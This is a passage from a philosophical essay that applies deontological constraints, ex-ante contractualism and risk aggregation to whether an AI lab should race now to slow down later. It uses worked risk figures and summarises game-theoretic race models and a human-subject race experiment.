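- **Five Killings:** Protagonist refrains, and the five murders go ahead.
- **One Killing to Prevent Five:** Protagonist kills one person, and the five survive.
- **Failed Prevention:** Protagonist kills one person to save the five, but they are murdered anyway.
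- **Six Killings:** the five murders go ahead, and there is one more ordinary murder, which was not an attempt to save anyone.

Say that one outcome is *vastly* preferable to another if the preference for it should be stronger than the preference for avoiding one ordinary murder. In a slightly simplified form, the argument is:

1. Five Killings is preferable to One Killing to Prevent Five, because Protagonist ought to refrain and we should prefer that he does as he ought.
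2. One Killing to Prevent Five is vastly preferable to Failed Prevention.
3. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings.
4. So Five Killings is vastly preferable to Six Killings.
5. But these two outcomes differ by only one ordinary murder, so Five Killings cannot be vastly preferable to Six Killings.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. Once Protagonist has killed the one, nothing can bring him back, but it still matters enormously whether the other five live. Saying it matters less would show too little concern for them. Chappell argues that the contradiction arises even if onlookers are only permitted, not required, to prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five.

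#### When the five killings would be Ann's

The murderers in Chappell's example are other people, but we can replace all five with Ann herself. Suppose she will kill the five victims in her sleep tomorrow unless she kills the stranger today, and Ben is watching her. If she has already killed the stranger, Ben should hope very strongly that this saves the five. Steps 2 to 5 therefore still hold. A deontologist who says that Ann must not kill the stranger, and that Ben should hope she doesn't, faces the same contradiction.

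The first step is more doubtful if Ann is free not to kill the five. She ought to refrain on both days, so the outcome she ought to bring about contains no killings. Ben can hope for that outcome without preferring Five Killings to anything. Protagonist cannot bring about an outcome without killings, because he cannot make the five murderers refrain.

This only partly solves the robust deontologist's problem. Ben may know that Ann will kill the five if she spares the stranger. We can then ask whether he hopes that she spares the stranger and later kills the five, or that she kills the stranger today. If he hopes that she spares the stranger, Chappell's argument applies again. If he hopes that she kills the stranger, he hopes that she does something wrong. As in the debate about Professor Procrastinate, a lot depends on whether Ben should take her predicted failure as given.

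A time-relative constraint can also be quiet within a single life. As with the runaway train, Ann may hope on Sunday that she will do wrong on Monday, and wish on Tuesday that she had. The constraint requires her to refrain only on Monday. If it is odd for Ard to hope that someone else acts wrongly, it is at least as odd for Ann to hope this of herself on every day but one. A victim-based view can avoid this, because the stranger's status gives her the same reason to oppose killing him on all three days. But if she therefore prefers that she spare him even when the five killings are unavoidable, she again faces the problem for the robust view.

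#### Replies to Chappell

In *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, Chappell advises giving up the quiet view and trying to rescue the robust one. He says most ethicists evidently disagree, but names Jake Zuehl and Andrew Moon as exceptions among the deontologists who have given him feedback.

In a comment on *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, Angra replied that preferring the lesser of two evils does not mean cheering for it. An onlooker who would rather one person died than five could be appalled at the five murderers, and not at the person who rightly refused to kill. Chappell accepted that this reply is available but was not sure it removes the awkwardness. The reply carries over fairly easily to the intrapersonal case, where Ben can be appalled at what Ann does tomorrow without blaming her for sparing the stranger today.

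Angra also described six killers who each want to murder someone for fun. If the sixth succeeds, the other five will fail. It seems that an impartial onlooker should prefer that the sixth succeeds. Chappell agreed that this is intuitive but did not immediately see how to reconcile it with what he thinks deontologists should say when an agent deliberately kills one person as a means. If we may prefer one wrongful killing to five here, then a theory is not necessarily mistaken because it allows us to hope that someone acts wrongly.

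Another commenter suggested adding a constraint against letting someone die as a means. Ard would then have to stop the agent from pushing the man if he could, even while wishing he were too far away to help. Ben could not stand by while Ann killed the stranger just because the death would be useful. This constraint makes the quiet view less objectionable in practice, but Ben would still regret being able to intervene.

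Chappell (2026), in *Replacing Unfortunate Norms*, concludes that either consequentialism is correct, or morality is lamentable and people who care about others should coordinate against it. A quiet deontologist could reply that real people are bad at judging when breaking a constraint would do more good, so it is usually better if everyone respects constraints. This is a good reason to teach and enforce constraints, but it would not apply if we somehow knew that a violation would do more good, and those are the cases Chappell has in mind.

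The dispute affects how outsiders should judge an AI lab. A regulator who takes the quiet view could think that a lab wrongs people by racing now and still hope that it races, if she is convinced that this will harm fewer people. On the robust view, the wrong to those people gives her a reason to want the lab to hold back. If there is a constraint against letting people be harmed as a means, she might also have to stop a lab even though she hopes that it races.

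### Verdicts on one killing now or five later

The table applies to a case in which Ann will kill five people tomorrow unless she kills the stranger today, no harmless precaution would save the five, and she has not yet started a threat to any of them.

| View | May Ann kill the stranger today? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Act consequentialism | Yes, and she ought to | Fewer people die |
| Simple agent-relativity | Yes, and she does better by her own aim if she does | She kills fewer people over her lifetime |
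| Portmore's Kantsequentialism | No, though preventing dozens of her own murders might be enough | She would treat him as a mere means |
| Côté's duty to minimize | Yes, and she must, if killing him is necessary to avoid the later killings | Consistency between her choices over time |
| Johnson's time-relative constraint | No | The constraint concerns what she does now |
| Inviolability account (Kamm and Bruns) | No, by inference from the account | His status does not depend on who would kill the five |
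| Steuwer's relational view | No | How she stands to him as a would-be victim |
| Civic trust (Preston-Roedder) | No, by inference from the account | A trustworthy person would kill nobody on either day |

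## How the comparison changes when the violations are risks

Ann's killings are certain, but a lab that races will probably kill nobody, because even a dangerous period of AI development may pass without a catastrophe. So it is less clear what the lab would be violating. Perhaps a constraint on killing covers risky acts only because they may turn out to be killings, or perhaps imposing a risk is itself a violation, whether or not anyone dies. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone seems to have wronged the people he drove past, so endangering people can plausibly be wrong in itself.

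### What a lab could minimize

A lab that wants to keep its violations to a minimum could try to minimize:

- the number of times it imposes a serious risk
- the total probability that it causes a catastrophe
- the number of deaths it can expect to cause

An example shows how much depends on the choice. Its figures are invented and cover only the risk that the lab itself imposes.

| Plan | Early risk | Late risk | Lab's total risk |
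|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Race, then slow down | 3% | 5% | 7.85% |
| Race, then fail to slow down | 3% | 12% | 14.64% |
| Abstain | 0% | 0% | 0%, though rivals' risk remains |

Under the steady plan, the lab races more slowly, so it has no lead to use later. If the lab races and then fails to slow down, its late risk is 12% instead of 10%, because it reaches the late stage with less safety research done.

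To get the totals, let p1 be the chance that the lab causes a catastrophe at the early stage, and p2 the chance that it causes one at the late stage if the early stage has passed safely. The chance that it gets through both stages safely is (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so its total risk is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

For the three plans that involve building, this gives:

- Steady: 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9%
- Race, then slow down: 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 7.85%
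- Race, then fail to slow down: 1 − 0.97 × 0.88 = 14.64%

If we count risk impositions, racing does not minimize violations, because the lab imposes a risk twice whether it races or follows the steady plan. Counting each month of work separately may even favour the steady plan, since a lab that slows down at the late stage spends more months there. The expected number of impositions is slightly lower if the lab races, at 1.97 compared with 1.99 on the steady plan. It would be absurd to call this an improvement, because the number is lower only due to the greater chance that the lab kills everyone at the early stage and so never imposes the late risk.

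The total probability of catastrophe is a better measure for someone who wants to defend racing, but racing reduces it only if the lab is likely enough to slow down. Let q be the chance that it does. Racing then has a lower expected risk than the steady plan if

7.85q + 14.64(1 − q) < 10.9,

which is true when q is above about 55%. A lab with an even chance of keeping its promise would do better on the steady plan. Whether real labs would do better than that depends on their incentives and their record.

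The 55% figure depends heavily on the other numbers. If a lab that failed to slow down faced a late risk of 10%, the same as on the steady plan, q would need to be only about 37%. If racing carried an early risk of 5% instead of 3%, q would need to be about 83%. Above an early risk of about 6.2%, racing would be worse than the steady plan even if the lab were certain to slow down.

Expected deaths give the same ranking if any catastrophe would kill everyone. With a world population of 8 billion, expected deaths are about 870 million if the lab follows the steady plan, 630 million if it races and then slows down, and 1.17 billion if it races and doesn't. The ranking can change if early catastrophes would be much smaller. For example, if an early catastrophe would kill a million people and a late one would kill everyone, racing causes fewer expected deaths as long as q is above about 26%. So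 if today's systems could cause only limited disasters, the case for racing is stronger when judged by expected deaths than by the chance of a catastrophe.

Abstaining is best on all three measures, though the risk from rivals remains.

### Endangering people for their own benefit

When Ann kills a stranger so that she will not kill five other people, the stranger loses his life and the five benefit. Racing is different because most people alive at the early stage will still be alive at the late stage. For example, if the lab is sure to slow down, racing reduces the chance that it will kill Rosa, a healthy woman of 30, from 10.9% under the steady plan to 7.85%, so racing doesn't sacrifice her for anyone else.

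Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, uses a trolley case to show why this might matter. Three people are trapped in three suitcases, and nobody knows who is in which. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and you can stop it by toppling the third from a footbridge. Toppling it lowers each person's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third, so it is in everyone's interest, although it involves killing someone as a means. If everyone knew who was on the footbridge, toppling the suitcase would no longer be in that person's interest.

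Someone who accepts constraints might therefore permit the killing only while nobody knows who will die. Kowalczyk calls this "ex-ante deontology", where "ex ante" means before the outcome is known. He thinks it should appeal to followers of Nozick, who based constraints on the idea that people lead separate lives and a person who is sacrificed gets no greater good in return. This reason seems to disappear if the act improves the victim's own chances.

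Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a similar idea as part of contractualism, the theory that an act is right only if it can be justified to each person. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves all of them but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks we should choose the riskier vaccine, even though we can expect about 1,000 children to die.

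He argues for this by considering one child at a time. Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 to a child, a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 for certain, while the risky one has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. If we cared only about her, we would choose the risky vaccine. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each child that we did what was best for her, given what we knew.

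Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, also reasons from individuals to groups. He argues that it is fine to act in a person's expected interests when dealing with her alone, and that many such acts can add up to one that affects a whole group. In a version of his example that Kowalczyk discusses, three buttons each improve one person's chances of surviving. If you should press each button for the sake of the person it helps, it seems you should press all three, even if the result is the same as toppling the suitcase.

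Kowalczyk finds a gap in this argument. Whether you should press the first button may depend on whether you will press the others. If pressing it will lead you to press all three, you are in effect deciding whether to topple the suitcase, and someone who thinks toppling it would be wrong has no reason to press the first button. The lab's choice is similar, because the value of racing now depends on what the lab will do later.

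Neither example matches an extinction risk exactly. In the vaccine case, some children will almost certainly die, but we don't know which. In an extinction, everyone would die together, so the chance that someone dies is the same as the chance that Rosa does. Smaller disasters are more like the vaccine case. If an accident at the early stage were certain to kill 1,000 people at random, each person's risk would be only one in 8 million, but the lab would know it was going to kill people. Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, mentions the possibility that we should sometimes consider the chance that someone will suffer a harm, instead of each person's own chance. By that standard, a lab can't dismiss such accidents just because each person's risk is tiny.

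#### Whether a lower total risk answers Rosa's complaint

The lab could tell Rosa that it raced in her interest, and racing is better for her than the steady plan. But the lab creates the risk at both stages, whereas the children in Frick's example need rescuing from a virus that the doctors did not create. If the lab were dealing only with Rosa, it would be offering to expose her to a 3% chance of death now so that it could expose her to a 5% chance later instead of 10%, and she would ask it to impose neither risk.

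So Rosa's interests favour abstaining unless she has something else to gain from the lab's work, such as a cure for a disease. The cure would then justify racing, and the fact that the lab would otherwise have endangered her more would add little to the justification.

Doing what is good for Rosa is also different from having her permission. A surgeon must not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would improve her chances of survival. Setiya (2020) argues in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights* that ignorance of who will die affects the ethics of killing. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya thinks it is hard to weigh a person's interest in surviving against her autonomy, so when nobody knows who is in which suitcase, you may either topple one or refrain. Kowalczyk prefers to treat a loss of autonomy as a harm. On this view, if a Jehovah's Witness would lose enough by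 receiving a blood transfusion against her will, the transfusion is not in her interest even if it saves her life.

Either way, the lab has to take Rosa's lack of consent into account. It also has less excuse for not asking than the person on the footbridge, who has no time to ask anyone. The early stage may last for years, long enough for legislatures to debate the plan and set limits on it. A legislative vote would not be Rosa's consent, but it would be better than letting the lab decide for her.

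#### Ambulances

Kamm uses ambulance cases to ask when a policy that improves everyone's prospects can justify harming someone later. Suppose a town buys a fast ambulance, knowing that it will save ten patients for each pedestrian it hits by accident. No resident knows whether he will be a patient or a pedestrian, but the ambulance improves everyone's prospects, so buying it seems permissible.

Now suppose the town could save still more patients by ordering the driver not to brake for a pedestrian when braking would cost several patients their lives. This rule could also improve everyone's chances in advance. But if the driver sees a man in the road and has time to stop, it is hard to believe he may run the man over. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes a similar case, in which Maria will die unless she gets to a hospital quickly, and Wilfred is stuck on a narrow bridge in her way.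 It seems she must not drive over him. Kowalczyk cites Kamm in connection with the view that there is a weighty prohibition on harming people even when harming them is in everyone's interest.

Kowalczyk explains that Thomson for a time thought a killing could be permissible if it had earlier been to everyone's advantage that one of them would later be killed, and all that had changed was that people now knew who it would be. This exception to the prohibition on killing could allow the driver to run over the pedestrian. Kowalczyk objects that it makes the ethics of a killing depend on the distant past. If someone had predicted in 1990 that three particular people would be caught in a trolley accident in 2020, it should not matter in 2020 whether he had also predicted which of them would be on the footbridge.

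Frick's theory includes a "decomposition test", which Kowalczyk compares to choosing a plan in light of what one expects to do later. One way to apply this idea is to check whether each step, when the agent takes it, is in the interest of the people it affects. Buying the fast ambulance passes this check, but running over the pedestrian does not.

The lab's plan is better than the order not to brake, because it doesn't require the lab to kill anyone it can identify. Slowing down at the late stage would be better for everyone than going at full speed. But the ambulance rescues people from illnesses and accidents that the town did not cause. A closer comparison is a town that sends out its ambulances recklessly this year to earn money for better brakes next year. If the ambulances carried no patients, the residents would want to keep them in the garage.

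### People who gain nothing from slowing down later

Racing is worse than the steady plan for anyone who will die of other causes before the late stage begins. Suppose Walter has heart disease and will die of it just before then if the lab doesn't kill him first. The lab has a 1% chance of killing him on the steady plan and a 3% chance if it races, and he won't be alive to benefit if it slows down later.

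For other people, it depends on how likely they are to live that long. Let s be the chance that a person will reach the late stage if there is no early catastrophe. If the lab is sure to slow down, racing reduces the chance that it will kill her when

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 × s < 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 × s,

which is true when s is above about 40%. If there is only an 80% chance that the lab slows down, s has to be above about 54%. So the people who need the lab to keep its word include some who are fairly likely to reach the late stage.

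Even this makes racing look better for old people than it is, because an earlier death costs a person more of her life. Suppose Edith would otherwise live for exactly seven more years. An early catastrophe would happen right away, and a late one five years from now, when she had two years left. On the steady plan, she loses on average

0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 2 ≈ 0.27 years,

but if the lab races and slows down, she loses

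0.03 × 7 + 0.97 × 0.05 × 2 ≈ 0.31 years.

Racing makes it less likely that the lab will kill her, but it is still worse for her.

Many people could be in Walter's position. At the rate Bostrom mentions, about 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 124 million people would die during a two-year early stage. Racing might shorten that stage, so fewer people would die before it ended, but some still would. For them, the plan is more like Ann's killing of the stranger, because they bear an extra risk for other people's benefit.

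#### Whether it matters that nobody knows who they are

A defender of racing might say that few people know they will die before the late stage. Ten healthy 30-year-olds may all expect to benefit from racing, even though one of them will die in a car accident next year. On Frick's approach, the lab can justify the plan to all ten because it was in each one's interest when the lab chose it.

Rüger doubts that ignorance can make this much difference. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You can let the villain shoot at Zeta's box and kill her, or let him shoot at the other 25 boxes, where stronger glass will stop the bullets but the hostages will be disfigured. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. A life in full health is worth 10 and a disfigured life is worth 9.5. Contractualists think you should save Zeta, because no other hostage has nearly as much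 to lose.

Suppose you can't see who is in the weak box. If the villain shoots at it, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, which gives each an expected value of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, that value is about 9.52. So, given what is known, it is in everyone's interest for the villain to kill the person in the weak box. Rüger finds it implausible that you should save her if the boxes are transparent but let her die if they are opaque.

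The same problem arises for the lab. It would be strange if racing were permissible until someone gave the lab a list of the people who would die before the late stage. Kowalczyk shows that ex-ante deontology can give an agent a reason to avoid learning who the victims would be. In one of his cases, you can topple the suitcase at noon or wait until one o'clock, when you will know who is on the footbridge. Waiting and then toppling it would spare the survivors an hour of listening to the victim scream. But you know that once you have seen the victim, you will think it wrong to proceed, so a version of the view that takes your later choice into account implies that you should act at noon.

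Kowalczyk concludes that we should reject constraints altogether. He also argues against the less drastic response of keeping the constraint even when nobody knows who will be harmed. A commenter on *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a recent post that restates Kowalczyk's argument, replies that people almost never face uncertainty this tidy and prefers to keep following rules such as "don't lie". This doesn't answer the argument, but it is a fair warning about the lab's case, because the lab's leaders have to guess at all the figures in the example. They do know, however, that many people now in hospices will die before the late stage.

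### Single acts and whole plans

A constraint against imposing risks has to set a limit below which risks are allowed, because banning all risk would ban driving. But a lab imposes risks many times, so it matters whether the limit applies to each act or to the combined risk of everything the lab does.

If a limit on risk applies to each act, a lab can get around it by dividing its work into smaller pieces. The steady plan's late risk of 10%, spread evenly over 20 months, is about 0.5% a month. A limit of 1% on each month's work would allow all of it. So it seems the limit must apply to the whole plan, or at least to large parts of it.

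Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a related difficulty for constraints under uncertainty. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You are not sure whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose you may shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%. If there are two skiers in separate places, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, which is above the limit, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

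Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individual people. Each skier can object to the risk that he is innocent and will be killed, but no person made up of both skiers exists to object to the combined risk of 7.84%. So if you may shoot each of them, you may shoot both.

This is a good answer when the risks fall on different people, but it doesn't help the lab, because the lab endangers Rosa at both stages. Suppose the limit is 6%. If the lab races now and slows down later, neither its early risk of 3% nor its late risk of 5% exceeds the limit, but together they give Rosa a 7.85% chance of dying. Because both risks fall on her, she can object to the total. Someone who thinks morality protects individuals therefore has a reason to add up the risks each person faces over time, even if they refuse to add up risks to different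 people.

Adding up the risks over time also helps the lab, because it gives a reason to compare racing with the steady plan as a whole instead of condemning racing simply because 3% is more than 1%. But it sets a limit on the lab too. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that absolutists may want good consequences to justify small risks of violating a duty but not large ones. This is hard to make precise, since if some benefit justifies a small risk, a larger benefit would seem to justify a larger risk. If there is a risk that no benefit could justify, the lab can't defend taking it by showing that its other plan was worse.

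#### Risks the lab has already taken

Once the early stage has passed safely, should the lab still count the risk it took then? Lazar considers a similar question about choices an agent may have to repeat. In the podcast *Ethics and Expectations*, a villain sets up a trolley problem in which pulling a lever may either stop the trolley or send it round a loop, where it kills someone and returns to the same junction.

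To see why this is difficult, suppose that five people will die if you do nothing, and that each pull of the lever is equally likely to stop the trolley harmlessly or send it round the loop, where it kills one new person. If you keep pulling until the trolley stops, you can expect one person to die, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, which is better than five. But each time the trolley goes round and kills someone, you face the same choice again. You can still expect to lose only one more person by continuing, even after five people have died on the loop.

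Some philosophers of war think an agent in such a position has a "proportionality budget", a limit set at the outset on how much harm the goal can justify. Once she has used it up, she must stop. On this view, you might have to leave the lever alone after the first death and let the five die. Lazar thinks this is too severe. Others count only harms still to come, so earlier deaths make no difference to what you may do now.

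A risk budget is easier to defend for the lab than for the person at the lever. Five people die if you leave the lever alone, whereas the lab imposes no further risk once it stops building. If the lab may impose a total risk of 8% and has already imposed 3%, it should stop when the remaining work would take the total over 8%. Without a budget, the lab could judge each stage without counting the risk it has already imposed. Its leaders could justify the early risk by the low total they expect, then ignore that total when the late stage turns out to be more dangerous than they thought.

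One could object that risks differ from deaths because, if the early stage passes safely, the lab has killed nobody and the earlier danger leaves Rosa no worse off at the late stage. This is a good reason not to subtract the early risk from her remaining chances of survival. But the lab justified the early risk on the condition that it would impose less risk later, and that condition still applies.

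### How the rival views judge the example

On simple agent-relativity, if the lab is minimizing the total probability of catastrophe, it should prefer racing to the steady plan when its chance of slowing down is above 55%. If it is instead minimizing the number of times it imposes a risk, it has no reason to race. Côté's duty to minimize would have the same implications if the lab could not abstain.

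Racing adds 2 points of early risk and removes about 5 points of late risk, after allowing for the chance that the late stage never comes. On Portmore's teleological approach, racing is therefore worthwhile only if a point of early risk counts less than about 2.5 times as much as a point of late risk. If the lab has an 80% chance of slowing down, racing removes only about 3.7 late points, and the threshold falls to about 1.8.

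If we extend Johnson's time-relative constraint to risk, it forbids the lab from imposing a 3% risk now, even if doing so would keep the lab from imposing a 10% risk later. A 1% chance of killing everyone is surely serious enough to violate the constraint, so the constraint also forbids the steady plan's early 1% risk. When the late stage comes, it forbids the risk that the lab would impose then.

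Victim-based views have a harder time explaining why racing is worse than the steady plan in a case like Rosa's. She can't complain, as the stranger Ann kills can, of being sacrificed for other people, because she is one of the people who benefit. She can still object that the lab endangers her at all when it could abstain. Walter can make both complaints. Even if the lab is certain to slow down, it is trying to make other people safer after his death by tripling the chance that it will kill him.

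## Whether racing now secures a usable lead

The plan's third premise is that racing now lengthens the lab's lead. This depends on how fast its nearest rival would go in either case. Suppose a lab gains one unit of capability a month at full speed and half a unit at half speed. The lab starts three units ahead, and safety research advances by half a unit a month whatever the labs do. After a year:

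| Lab's speed | Rival's speed | Lab's lead | Growth in the gap between the best AI and safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 3 units | 6 units |
| Full | Half | 9 units | 6 units |
| Half | Full | The rival leads by 3 units | 3 units |
| Half | Half | 3 units | None |

If the rival's speed doesn't depend on the lab's, racing keeps a lead that the lab would otherwise lose to a full-speed rival, and triples its lead over a half-speed one. But if the rival matches the lab's speed, racing gains the lab nothing and leaves safety research six units further behind.

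If the rival speeds up to match the lab, racing can even shorten the lab's lead in time. A rival needs three months to cover three units at full speed and six months at half speed. So the lab is further ahead in months when both go slowly, as long as the rival doesn't speed up.

### A leader that races and then pauses

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and the danger generally grows with the distance between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

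Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

exp(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

Its own progress raises its profits, its rival's progress lowers them, and equal progress by both raises profits for both.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both wait for the threshold to reach them, then advance together at speed g.

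This only resembles the plan to race now and slow down later, because the leader's early racing doesn't lengthen its lead. The follower is racing just as fast, so the lead stays the same until the leader pauses, and then it shrinks. If the rival moves at speed 1, a leader that is G units ahead can pause for G units of time before the rival draws level, or slow to speed g for G/(1 − g). The leader also has a different reason for racing first, which is that a more capable firm earns more. The extra racing adds to the danger because it takes the leader further above the threshold.

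#### When the firms race and when they pace

A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Let h be the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as costly to a firm as the actual, changing danger does. Fudenberg and Koh find that:

- if h is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of the kind they consider has level firms pacing along the threshold forever;
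- if h is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- if h is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The lower limit is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both go at full speed instead of speed g. If the danger is smaller than this, the firms would rather both race than both go at speed g. The upper limit is the growth from its own progress that a firm gives up by slowing down alone. Its rival's progress hurts it either way, so the danger must be greater to justify slowing down alone than to justify slowing down together.

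In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and h is 0.9. The leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader uses its lead to pace safely until the rival catches up, and then races, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial rate of profit. If it races at once, it earns 0.3448. Both firms would do better if they paced together, but the leader can't bring that about by slowing down on its own.

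The leader's decision also depends on how far safety is from the threshold. When safety is far behind, the leader in the pacing profile never pauses, because waiting would mean too much lost growth and continued danger. A lab that raced hard early could reach the late stage in this position, with a lead it had no commercial reason to use.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms have the same top speed, so a leader can't pull away from a rival that races, though a real lab with better researchers or more chips might. They also assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a leader can't use its lead to do more safety research, which is the main purpose of the plan. Finally, they assume that firms care only about profit, and point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm a disaster would do to society.

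#### Building a lead in secret

In the setup so far, each firm sees its rival's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms deploy their AI models after a delay of L, so rivals learn about a model only when it comes out. Suppose both firms are pacing, and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival notices, the racing firm has a lead of L(1 − g). With a delay of six months and g = 1/2, that lead equals the progress a firm makes in three months at full speed. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

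Here racing does lengthen the lead, but only because the rival was holding back. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh use for moderate danger, the rival also stops holding back once it discovers the secret racing. The prospect of this response helps deter firms from racing secretly, but the longer discovery takes, the more a firm gains before it is caught. So when the danger, h, is moderate, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay before discovery is short enough. When h is below the moderate range, the firms can't sustain pacing however short the delay, and when h is above that range, they can sustain it however long the delay.

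### The price of a few months

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three labs using illustrative numbers. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, a constant share x for making its models more capable, and the rest for customers. When x is 50%, a lab finishes in 18 months. If all three labs choose 50%, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

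With Gan's other assumptions, the number of months a lab needs is approximately

T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)),

where x is a percentage. A lab that puts 25% of its computing power into capability research takes 22.1 months, so doubling its share to 50% saves only about four months. The saving is small partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each later level. Research output also rises only with the square root of the computing power that a lab puts into it.

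This formula gives a rough estimate of how much risk a lead adds. Suppose all three labs are at 50% and one goes to 95%, which leaves nothing for its customers. If the other two stay at 50%, it finishes in 14.6 months, 3.4 months ahead of them, and Gan's figures imply that the chance of a catastrophe rises from 75% to about 77%. If they also go to 95%, nobody has a lead, and the chance is 81%.

#### What makes the labs race

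Gan also asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. For a racing lab, the required reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ measures how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a lab accepts another month only if it reduces the total danger by about 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale. Under a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the labs' joint profits would justify the delay for a reduction of just 0.25 points.

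| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no advantage in the market from finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, most of the danger would disappear if finishing first brought no advantage in the market. But Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put 50% of their computing power into capability research, so the model doesn't independently show that competition for the market is what makes real labs race. The size of the effect also depends on the order of the calculation, because labs have a second reason to race, which is that each bears only some of the danger it creates. The market contest accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the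 common rule if Gan removes it before correcting this second cause, and 39% if he removes it afterwards. These figures fall to 69% and 20% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Even the lower figures are a problem for the plan, since they imply that labs go fast partly in the hope of getting ahead. Gan shows this by imagining that every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, each bears all the danger that its research adds, and the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. This is not a practical proposal as it stands, because real labs publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals would read the findings too.

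#### How rivals respond to one lab

In Gan's model, when one lab cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three labs followed the same rule. If the lab makes only a slight change, its rivals hardly respond, and with a smaller prize they would speed up when it slowed down. A defender of racing can fairly say that in this model a cautious lab would lose much of its position to rivals still going fast.

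But the labs in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it for the whole period, so none of them can race first and slow down later. Gan says his results could differ if, among other things, labs could change strategy or see who is ahead. The model therefore gives a rough estimate of what a lab gives up to gain a lead, but doesn't show what the lab could do with that lead.

### How people behave in a race

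*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gave an early model of how wanting to finish first can lead AI developers to sacrifice safety. Developers in the model choose only once, so they can't respond to a rival's progress. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studied a race with many rounds, in which some players start safely and then copy their opponent's last move. In this model, when the race is short and the prize large, unsafe development can spread even though everyone would do better if all were safe. If developing unsafely makes a player 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the risk of a personal disaster is between about 33% and 78%.

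In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and matched them in pairs, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

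Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds would have a 30% chance of a setback.

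The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onward. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted more Safe choices at 90%. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, although the researchers had expected it to.

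The result in the paper's title comes from a search for other patterns after these predictions had failed. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. This evidence is weak because the result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.048) and missed it when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113).

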